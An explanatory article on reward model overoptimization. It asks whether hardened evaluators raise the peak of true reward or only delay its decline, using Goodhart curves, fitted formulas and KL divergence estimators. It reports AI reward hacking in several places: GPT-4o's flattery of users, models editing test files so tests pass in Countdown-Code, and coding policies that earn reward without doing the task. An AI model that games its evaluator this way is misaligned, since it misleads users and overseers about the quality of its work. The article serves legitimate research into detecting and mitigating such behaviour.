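# Measuring whether a hardened evaluator raises the peak of true reward or only delays its decline

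## The gold standard, the proxy and the curve of overoptimization

Developers shape much of a language model's behavior by scoring its outputs and training it to produce more of what scores well. The model being trained is called the policy, and the same model before this training is the reference policy. A training run needs far more judgments than people can affordably give, so developers replace human judges with an automatic substitute, such as a learned model that predicts human preferences, a program that checks answers, another language model acting as judge, or a written rubric. Each of these is a proxy evaluator, because it stands in for a quality that nobody measures directly during the run.

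The substitution works early in training, when outputs with higher proxy scores usually are better. Later the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then drops, because training has reached outputs that the evaluator overrates. This later phase is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy does become better at earning the evaluator's score, which doesn't fully match what people want.

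OpenAI ran into overoptimization in April 2025 with an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users so much that it endorsed one who claimed to be a god, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release. Lambert's *Lecture 9* traces the failure to a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that measured flattery. Detecting overoptimization requires a measure separate from the one being optimized.

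### Fitting a reward model and optimizing against it

The proxy evaluator in most of this research is a reward model, a language model with a small added output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Researchers train it on comparisons in which a person has marked the better of two responses. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, a person should prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and researchers have to set a common zero before they compare reward models.

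This procedure constrains the scores of responses that resemble the ones people compared. Scores for responses unlike any of them are extrapolations, and optimization leads to those responses.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n puts more pressure on the evaluator, but the policy's parameters stay the same. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the parameters. It samples responses, scores them, makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeats with the updated policy. Because each round builds on the previous one, RL can move much further from the reference policy than best-of-n can at any practical n.

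*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy produces response A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The evaluator's score mixes true quality with a spurious feature that is strongest in C, giving 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. On ordinary samples the evaluator appears accurate, because it scores A above B and C is rare. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives the following averages.

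| n | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |

Four draws nearly always include an A and seldom include a C. With 64 draws, a C appears almost three-quarters of the time, and it wins whenever it appears. The proxy score rises down the whole table, so a developer who watched only that column would see steady progress.

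### How far the policy has moved

Optimization is measured in samples for best-of-n and in training steps for RL, so plotting both on one axis requires a common scale. Researchers usually use the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy, measured in nats. To calculate it, they take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy, then average over the optimized policy's outputs.

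Suppose the reference policy writes a formal reply one time in eight, and we discard all the others. Each remaining reply is now eight times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. OpenAI's 2022 technical post *Measuring Goodhart's law* states the general rule that keeping only the samples in a subset gives a divergence equal to the negative logarithm of that subset's original probability.

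Best-of-n roughly keeps the top 1/n of responses, and its divergence is a little under ln n, which grows slowly. With the models of the time, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with RL in tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed an n of around 60,000 to get as far. Many plots put the square root of the divergence, written d, on the horizontal axis. KL divergence is a common measure of optimization distance, meaning how far optimization has gone, although it is not strictly a distance because swapping the two policies changes its value.

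### An artificial truth

The vertical axis is harder to measure. Drawing the true-quality curve requires measuring true quality at many points during optimization, precisely enough to detect small differences, and doing this with human labels is very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing human labels with an artificial standard of true quality. Later studies of hardened evaluators use a method that originated in this design.

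The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, and treated its score as true quality. This model is the gold standard, and its score is the gold reward. The policy generated 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the gold model labeled the response with the higher gold reward as the preferred one. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n (up to n = 60,000) or PPO, a common RL algorithm. At this stage they used the gold model only to score the results, not to optimize the policy.

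Every reward model's scores were shifted so that the reference policy averaged zero. As KL divergence increased, the proxy score climbed throughout, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Simple formulas fitted the gold reward well. The plot of gold reward against optimization distance is called the overoptimization curve.

Results for a single prompt are much rougher than the curve. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among the answers. At n = 10 the winning response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. By n = 30,000 the winner was a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. Gold reward on a single prompt can therefore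 go up, down and up again, and the smooth hump appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also rated the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge, so it is a fallible evaluator even though the experiment defines its score as the true reward.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment doesn't capture any gap between the gold labels and what people actually want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. This similarity deserves more worry than it usually gets, because a policy could indefinitely exploit an error that the proxy and the gold model share without causing a fall in gold reward. Anthropic's researchers used a similar design in the same year, as Lambert describes. They split their human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and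 scored it with both. Because the two models were the same size and were trained on halves of one dataset, they probably share many errors.

Researchers still use the setup in 2026, with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting the sampled responses toward higher proxy scores, which is an idealized version of RL. Because they trained no policy, their curves don't show what happens when RL moves beyond the responses the reference policy would plausibly write.

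The gold standard varies from study to study. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model in some runs and GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial language model, in others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses no learned gold model. Its tasks let the researchers compute exactly whether each reason a model cites for a decision is causally relevant, so the gold reward has no errors that a proxy could share. Few real tasks allow this calculation, so most studies use a bigger model instead.

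### Ways to harden the evaluator

A developer who expects a curve like this can stop optimizing early or try to make the proxy evaluator harder to exploit. Evaluator hardening is any change to the evaluator made for the second purpose.

- **Size.** The developer trains a reward model with more parameters on the same comparisons.
- **Data.** The developer collects more comparisons, sometimes fresh ones from the policy as it changes.
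- **Ensembles.** Several reward models score each output, and the developer combines their scores, for instance by taking the average or the lowest.
- **Training against exploits.** In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), the researchers use RL to generate responses that fool a reward model, then add those responses to its training data.
- **Smoothing.** *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, replaces an image's score with the lowest score among its near neighbors, so that an isolated spike in the reward earns nothing.

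Any of these can move the peak of the curve later, and reports of success often rest on that kind of evidence, which is ambiguous. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with attack-hardened reward models tended to drift less from the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred them to policies trained with the ordinary reward model. The judge's preference supports hardening. The smaller drift is weaker support, since a policy that is only moving more slowly toward the same exploits would also drift less. Comparing finished policies also doesn't show what further training would have done to either.

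Other results look more like a delayed decline. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the researchers repeatedly updated a proxy that predicted only an expert model's numerical scores. Each update brought the proxy back into line with the expert, but overoptimization returned within 200 RL steps each time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up significantly better. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* summarizes earlier work on ensembles as showing that they "can slow (but not prevent)" the exploitation of a reward model.

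The three-response example shows how different these outcomes can be. Suppose a hardened evaluator recognizes nine out of ten C responses and scores them below everything else. The peak rises from 0.84 to 0.89 and moves from n = 4 to n = 8. True quality still falls afterward, but about ten times later, reaching 0.54 at n = 640, which is roughly its value at n = 64 under the old evaluator. Suppose instead that hardening slightly reduces C's spurious bonus, so that every C scores 0.60, just under A. C then can't outscore A however many responses are sampled, and true quality climbs to 0.9 and stays there. A change that only weakened the training signal, so that every gain and loss took more steps, would also delay the peak, but it wouldn't raise the peak or prevent the decline after it.

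A developer who could see the gold reward would stop at its peak and care only about the peak's height. In a real training run, nobody can see the gold reward, and more computing power is always available for further optimization. So when a hardened evaluator moves the peak, the developer needs to know whether it has improved the best attainable result, made it safer to optimize past the peak, or only delayed the same failure.

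## How a raised ceiling differs from a delayed decline

G(d) is the gold reward at optimization distance d from the reference policy, measured relative to that policy's reward, so G(0) = 0. Three features of this curve matter to a developer who hardens an evaluator. The ceiling, H, is the highest gold reward on the curve. The peak location, d*, is the distance at which the policy reaches it. The tail is the part of the curve beyond d*, which may decline, level off or rise again.

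Hardening can change one of these and leave the others nearly unchanged. The two hardened evaluators in the three-response example have nearly equal ceilings, about 0.15 and 0.16 above the reference policy, but true reward declines in the tail only with the one that misses some Cs.

A delay in its purest form is a pace-only change. The hardened evaluator then gives the baseline curve stretched along the distance axis by some factor c greater than 1:

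G_hard(d) = G_base(d/c)

With c = 2, the policy has to travel twice as far for every gain and every loss. The peak moves from d* to c times d*, and the same decline follows at a slower rate. Gold reward stays close to its peak over a range of distances c times as wide, which gives a developer who has to guess when to stop more room for error. But the ceiling stays the same, so the best attainable policy is no better than before, and reaching it takes more optimization.

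A pure delay also lowers gold reward at every distance before the baseline's peak at d*, because the baseline curve is still rising there and the stretched curve lags behind it. This holds for any curve that rises to a single peak. Conversely, if a hardened evaluator gives at least as much gold reward as the baseline all the way to d*, and its gold reward is still rising there, its ceiling must be higher.

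### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues found one formula for gold reward under best-of-n and another under RL. Both give the reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence.

- Best-of-n: G(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: G(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the evaluator's errors pull it back down. Both constants depend on properties of the evaluator, such as its size.

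The researchers found these formulas by trying alternatives, not by deriving them from a theory, so the evidence for them is how well they predict. The best-of-n formula predicts well. The researchers chose it using samples up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before extending the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still worked. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small distances. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. Replacing ln d with a power of d adds a third constant, and the best fits used such small powers that the result was close to the logarithm again.

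The slope is zero at the peak, which is enough to find d* and H. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β) and H = α²/(4β).

(In one caption the researchers give α/(2β) as the maximum gold score. It is the location of the peak, not its height.) For RL the slope is α − β − β ln d. It reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1, and at that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and H = βd*.

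Both formulas become simpler when d* is the unit of distance. Let u = d/d*, so that the peak is at u = 1. For best-of-n, α is 2H/d* and β is α/(2d*). For RL, β is H/d* and α is β(1 + ln d*). Substituting these gives

- Best-of-n: G = H(2u − u²)
- RL: G = Hu(1 − ln u)

So α and β are another way of writing H and d*, and either pair determines the whole curve, including its tail. Gold reward returns to the reference policy's level at 2d* under best-of-n and at about 2.7d* under RL. Both curves then keep falling without limit.

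So neither formula can describe a plateau or a second rise. Fitting them can show that hardening raised the ceiling or moved the peak, but a change in the tail alone would appear only as a poor fit. The formulas must also eventually fail if the gold reward has a minimum.

### What stretching does to the coefficients

If a hardened evaluator only delays the decline, d becomes d/c in both formulas and the peak height H stays the same. In the best-of-n formula, this turns α into α/c and β into β/c², so α²/β, which equals 4H, doesn't change. In the RL formula, it turns α into (α + β ln c)/c and β into β/c, so βe^(α/β), which equals eH (about 2.7H), doesn't change.

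A researcher with fitted coefficients for two evaluators can therefore compute this quantity for each. If the quantity is the same but the peaks are in different places, the fitted difference between the evaluators is a pure delay. If the quantity is larger for the hardened evaluator, the ceiling is higher too.

The coefficients also give a quicker check. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the origin, and stretching divides it by c. The ceiling is H = αd*/2, so if the peak moves later and α does not fall, the ceiling rises at least in proportion to d*. If α falls by the same factor that d* grows, the ceiling stays the same.

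The RL formula has no finite slope at the origin, but the gold reward at d = 1, which equals α because ln 1 = 0, can be used in a similar way. Stretching any curve that peaks beyond d = 1 lowers this value. So if the peak comes later and the gold reward at d = 1 has not fallen, the ceiling has again risen.

Retraining the evaluator during the run would raise the peak of true reward as well as delay it, according to a calculation by Gao and colleagues from their RL formula. They assumed that developers collect fresh human feedback and fit a new reward model k times over the course of a run, that α and β stay the same each time, and that the distances covered add up. The final gold reward is then d(α − β ln d + β ln k). This is the original curve stretched by a factor of k along both the distance and reward axes, so the peak comes k times later and is k times higher. The researchers did not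 test this result, and they expect it to break down when k is large and each leg of the run is very short.

### Three evaluators side by side

This example uses invented numbers in the best-of-n formula. The baseline evaluator has α = 1 and β = 0.25, so its ceiling is 1 and its peak is at d = 2. A pace-only hardened evaluator with c = 2 has α = 0.5 and β = 0.0625. A hardened evaluator that raises the ceiling has α = 1 and β = 0.125. Both hardened evaluators move the peak to d = 4.

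| d | KL (nats) | n, roughly | Baseline | Pace-only | Raised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A developer who compares the two evaluators at d = 3 finds 0.94 for the pace-only evaluator and 0.75 for the baseline, and will probably report an improvement. But the best attainable result has not improved, because the baseline already reached 1.00 at n = 150, with less than a hundredth of the samples. At d = 2, the pace-only evaluator gives 0.75 and the baseline 1.00, so the developer might discard the hardened evaluator as harmful. The curves cross near n = 3,300, so a comparison at a single n favors the baseline below that point and the pace-only evaluator above it.

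The evaluator with the raised ceiling is ahead of the baseline in every row and passes the baseline's ceiling early, at about n = 10. To show that a ceiling has risen, it's enough to know the baseline's ceiling and find one distance at which the hardened evaluator clearly exceeds that ceiling, even if the new peak is never found. Showing that a change is pace-only is much harder, because it requires following the hardened curve to its own peak.

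For best-of-n that may be impossible. Doubling d quadruples the KL divergence, here from 4 to 16 nats. The divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so n, the number of samples per prompt, rises from about 150 to about 24 million. If an experiment stopped at n = 60,000, as Gao's did, true reward under the pace-only evaluator would be at 0.96 and still climbing. The researchers would see overoptimization under the baseline but not under the hardened evaluator, and could easily conclude that hardening had eliminated it.

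RL can get past the same delay with much less computation. In Gao's runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the peak were twice as far away in d, reaching it would take only about twice as much training.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some training methods have no separate proxy evaluator to harden. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives IPO and SLiC train the policy directly on recorded comparisons, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods also overoptimize. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts,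 using seven KL penalty strengths for each method. As a stand-in for gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, as it does under RL against a reward model. When the KL penalty was weak, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The exception was the largest model trained with IPO, which showed little or no decline.

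Gao's RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The two formulas look much the same near the peak but diverge further out. At twice the peak distance, the best-of-n formula predicts that the whole gain has gone, while the RL formula predicts that 61% of it remains. Data that fit both formulas equally well can therefore be used to locate the peak, but they are a poor basis for extrapolating far beyond it.

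The study also includes something close to a hardening experiment. Models trained with DPO tend to exploit length because people often prefer longer answers, so Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline. At low KL, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one.

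The lower start and remaining decline are what a pure delay would produce, but they don't establish one. Rafailov and colleagues suspect the correction may even have made overoptimization worse, which merely stretching the curve wouldn't do. The experiment does show that removing one known exploit can shift the curve without removing the decline, presumably because the policy has other features to exploit.

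### Tails that the formulas can't describe

An imperfect evaluator doesn't have to make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example in which the proxy score equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so best-of-n never causes a decline. Whether true reward declines depends on how the evaluator's errors relate to the outputs that optimization favors.

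*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes four shapes that true reward can take as best-of-n or a similar method applies more pressure. It can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. If it declines from the start, the reference policy is already the best policy, so H = 0 and a pure delay only slows the damage. If it improves steadily, there is no peak to compare, and a researcher has to determine whether the decline is absent or would appear under more pressure.

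A plateau needs a different formula, and the theory behind the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues includes one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator, the best possible gain grows in proportion to d until d reaches roughly the square root of ln M, then stays flat. More data raises the plateau without changing the early slope, so under this law extra data never merely delays the decline. However, the law describes the best gain available within a KL budget, which can't fall as the budget grows because a developer need not use all of it. A policy that keeps optimizing may still get worse. Their experiments measured how the height of the peak grows with M, not whether gold reward stays level beyond it.

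The tails of true-reward curves do vary in real training runs. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small coding task in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can also edit the test file. The proxy reward is whether the tests pass, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic is right, which the researchers can check exactly. The models that learned to cheat all had the same proxy and loophole, but some leveled off in true reward before they turned to cheating, while others gave up correct solutions they had already been producing.

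Gold reward can also plateau because the policy has stopped moving away from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to their RL runs, gold reward leveled off earlier in training but was the same at any given KL divergence as without the penalty. The penalty had acted like early stopping. Someone who plotted gold reward against training steps might credit the flatter tail to a better objective, but a plot against KL divergence would show that the policy followed the same curve but didn't get as far along it.

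### Delays and ceilings in training runs

Research on RL for reasoning tasks has met the same distinction from the other side. Its curves usually level off without falling, because the tasks have checkable answers and the training reward is close to the real goal. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such runs and fitted the pass rate R on held-out math problems as a function of computing power C:

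R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the level the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half of the gain is reached, and B sets the steepness. A pure delay multiplies C_mid by c and leaves A and B unchanged.

Many changes that researchers had thought would improve the final result, including data order, reward normalization and length penalties, turned out mostly to affect efficiency. Others moved the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at small scale ended up below their rivals at large scale. None of this work concerned hardened evaluators, but it is a good reason to be suspicious when a change looks better at one point in training.

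*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists verifier quality among the things that can move the ceiling, which suggests that hardening could raise it. It also includes the possibility that a gain comes from a change in the measurement, which the curves alone can't rule out. Hardening could cause such a gain by making the proxy share more of a learned gold model's errors, which would raise the peak in gold reward but not in real quality.

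Estimating a ceiling from a run that hasn't reached it is risky. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau in Khatri's formula usually lies far beyond the computing power available to most RL runs. Over the observed range, a straight line in the logarithm of computing power, which has no ceiling, fits about as well as Khatri's formula, and both explain more than 99% of the variation on average. Extrapolations to twice the computing power were accurate on math problems but less so on coding and planning.

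The most direct way to test for a delay is to keep training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a coding environment where policies learned to hack, earning reward without doing the task. Training on easier problems reduced hacking. To check whether the policies were only learning it more slowly, the researchers extended every run on the easy problems from 400 steps to 800. Rates of hacking and real performance hardly changed, and no difference was statistically significant. If the easier problems had only halved the speed at which policies learned to hack, hacking should have reached its usual level by step 800. A much longer delay remains possible in principle, but the extra 400 steps showed no sign of one.

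*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes RL with a verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers and rejects right ones. In this model, as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones, the amount of noise changes how fast the policy converges but not where it ends up, so a developer who reduced the noise would get the same final policy sooner. If the two pass equally often, training gives no systematic improvement, and if wrong answers pass more often, accuracy gets worse. The model treats the verifier's errors as noise, so these results may not apply to a policy that can learn to trigger errors on purpose.

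Whether a change acts only as a delay can also depend on the policy. Khalifa and colleagues varied the training data rather than the evaluator. Before RL, they gave three small models supervised training on 2,000 worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. In Llama-3.2-3B, cleaner data only delayed the cheating, which ended near 80% at every share. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the lowest share also reduced the final rate, to about 19% and 40% respectively, compared with roughly 45% to 52% at the higher shares. A study of only the Llama model or only the Qwen models would have missed this difference.

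## Choosing a measure of optimization distance

If a hardened evaluator only delays the decline in true reward, it stretches the overoptimization curve along its horizontal axis, so conclusions about the evaluator depend on what that axis measures. Changing the measure can alter where the peak falls, how steep the decline looks and which of two evaluators is ahead at a given distance, but it doesn't alter the height of either peak, provided both runs go far enough to reach theirs.

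### Steps, samples and computing power

Training steps are the easiest distance to record, because the training software already counts them. But the number of updates is a poor guide to how much the policy has changed, and the evaluator can affect how fast the policy changes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran PPO for 3,000 steps against most of their reward models, but for 6,000 against the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters, because the policy moved more slowly. If they had stopped every run at 3,000 steps, the largest model might have looked more robust only because less optimization had taken place.

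Policy size also affects the choice of measure. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both runs, but the larger policy had a lower KL divergence at any given step. A plot against steps would therefore show its peak later, even though the evaluator was the same.

Training steps are an even less reliable measure when the objective includes a KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence, subtracted from the proxy score. If hardening halves the spread of the evaluator's scores, an unchanged β restrains the policy twice as strongly. The decline in true reward then comes at a later step or not at all, and a researcher could easily credit the hardened evaluator for an effect of the stronger penalty.

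For best-of-n, the natural distance is n, which is exact and means the same thing for every evaluator. One batch of N responses is enough to compute the whole curve up to N. After sorting the responses by proxy score, a weighted average of their gold rewards gives the expected gold reward for any n up to N. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours.

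Measuring optimization distance by n makes small delays look large. In the three-response example, the partly hardened evaluator postponed the same loss of quality from n = 64 to n = 640. That tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats of KL, a distance that RL can easily cover.

Compute is the right axis for a developer with a fixed budget. It should include the compute used to generate responses, score them and update the policy. Suppose generating a response takes 1 unit of compute, scoring it with one reward model takes 0.2, and scoring it with an ensemble of five takes 1. Each response then takes 1.2 units with the single model and 2 with the ensemble. If the two evaluators gave identical curves in n, the ensemble's curve would look stretched by two-thirds on the compute axis, a delay due entirely to the extra compute used for scoring.

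### KL divergence under best-of-n

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, requires only n.

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 |

Going from 64 samples to 12,500 multiplies the cost by nearly 200 but d by only 1.6.

A theoretical bound supports plotting d instead of KL. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise expected gold reward by more than σ√(2K), or about 1.41σ for each unit of d. A straight line in d is therefore the best that any evaluator could achieve. If a curve bends below this line, the gap shows how much gold reward is lost to the evaluator's errors or an inefficient optimizer.

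*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which earlier studies had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better one, so the true divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

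The formula is accurate when the reference policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, as with long, open-ended answers. It is inaccurate for prompts with few plausible answers. Beirami and colleagues found it loose for "What is the capital of France?" even at n of about 20. They propose an estimator that also uses the reference policy's probability of producing the winning response, and it followed the true divergence closely in their tests.

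This matters for hardening because the formula doesn't depend on the evaluator. Plotting gold reward against it only relabels the n axis, so the plot can't show that two evaluators have moved the policy by different amounts. Pass/fail verifiers are the clearest case. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it can at most discard failing responses, so the divergence can't exceed the negative logarithm of the pass rate. That limit is 1.6 nats for a verifier that passes 20% of responses and 3.0 nats for a stricter version that passes 5%. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats for both.

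### Estimating KL for a trained policy

No such formula exists for RL, so researchers estimate the KL divergence from samples. The direct method is to draw responses from the trained policy and compute a log-ratio for each, which is its log-probability under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. The average log-ratio is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. But single log-ratios can be negative, so the average of a small sample can be too, though the true KL divergence never is.

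*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes an alternative that averages half the squared log-ratio. It is never negative, and it works very well when the two distributions are close. For two normal distributions 0.005 nats apart, it was off by 0.2% and had about a fourteenth of the noise. At 0.5 nats, it was 25% too high and most of the noise reduction was gone.

Overoptimized policies are usually much further away than that. Coste and colleagues used the half-squared estimator for their PPO runs. If the log-ratio averages 10, its square averages at least 100, so the half-squared estimate averages at least 50. Extending Schulman's normal example to a true divergence of 10 nats gives an average estimate of 60. At this distance, the half-squared estimator is more biased than the plain log-ratio and about ten times as noisy.

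Coste's plots for PPO extend to a KL of 150. If this is the half-squared estimate for whole responses, the true divergence is at most √300, or about 17 nats. Comparing 150 with the 10 or so nats that OpenAI typically reached before true quality fell would then make it seem that Coste's policies had gone 15 times as far. Coste and colleagues warn that their PPO and best-of-n plots have different KL scales, partly because of how they calculated KL.

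It can also be unclear whether a study applies the estimator to whole responses or to single tokens. The formula Coste and colleagues give doesn't specify which. Both are used as training penalties. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) squares the log-ratio of the whole response, while *KDRL* (2025), which trains a model to imitate a teacher, squares the log-ratio of each token and averages over tokens.

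This choice matters less with the plain log-ratio, because the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response. Their squares do not add up to its square. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each contributing 0.05 nats, and the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed. The true divergence is 10 nats. Half-squaring each token's log-ratio and summing the results gives 10.25, averaging them gives 0.05, and half-squaring the log-ratio of the whole response gives 60.

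Using one estimator throughout a study removes most, but not all, of the problem. The half-squared estimate depends on how much log-ratios vary between responses as well as on their average. Two policies with the same true KL can therefore have different estimates if one has changed evenly across responses and the other has changed drastically on a few.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) give a better estimator in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. It sums the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, instead of using only the token the policy chose. It is unbiased, is never negative and uses probabilities the models compute anyway. On a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, the plain log-ratio and this estimator both gave 6.76 nats, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. A third estimator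 from Schulman's post, which is popular in RL software and unbiased in theory, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Schulman had found it strictly better than the half-squared estimator in his small examples, but on language models it became unstable for some prompts.

The plain log-ratio is often precise enough for plotting a curve. In the normal example at 10 nats, 1,000 responses would give a standard error of about 0.14 nats.

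### Divergences that weigh rare outputs more heavily

Even a perfectly measured KL divergence can stay small when the probabilities of a few outputs change drastically, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1.

Suppose a trained policy behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time, but in the other 1% it produces an exploit that the reference policy would produce once in 100 million responses. The KL divergence is about 0.13 nats, less than for best-of-2 sampling. The chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, roughly the value for best-of-20,000. A plot against KL would therefore show exploitation starting almost at the origin, while a plot against chi-squared would show it very far out.

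Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a theoretical reason for preferring chi-squared. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's own outputs, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)).

The lower bound on true gain rises with the policy's proxy gain and falls with its distance. If proxy and true reward have a correlation of r = 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed, the guaranteed true gain under best-of-n is about 0.44 standard deviations at n = 4 and has disappeared by n = 32. Actual results can be much better, since the bound allows for the worst errors compatible with that correlation.

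Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared as a training penalty, not as an axis for plotting reward. In their language-model experiment, optimizing without a penalty reduced true reward from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. The difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27), so it is at best suggestive evidence for chi-squared in language models.

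Chi-squared has two drawbacks as an axis. It is hard to estimate because a few rare outputs dominate it. In the example above, a researcher who sampled 100 responses would miss the exploit more than a third of the time and estimate the divergence as near zero. Chi-squared also grows enormously when the policy starts doing something harmless that the reference policy almost never does, such as using an unusual opening phrase. An evaluator that rewarded the phrase would seem to withstand a huge amount of optimization before true reward fell.

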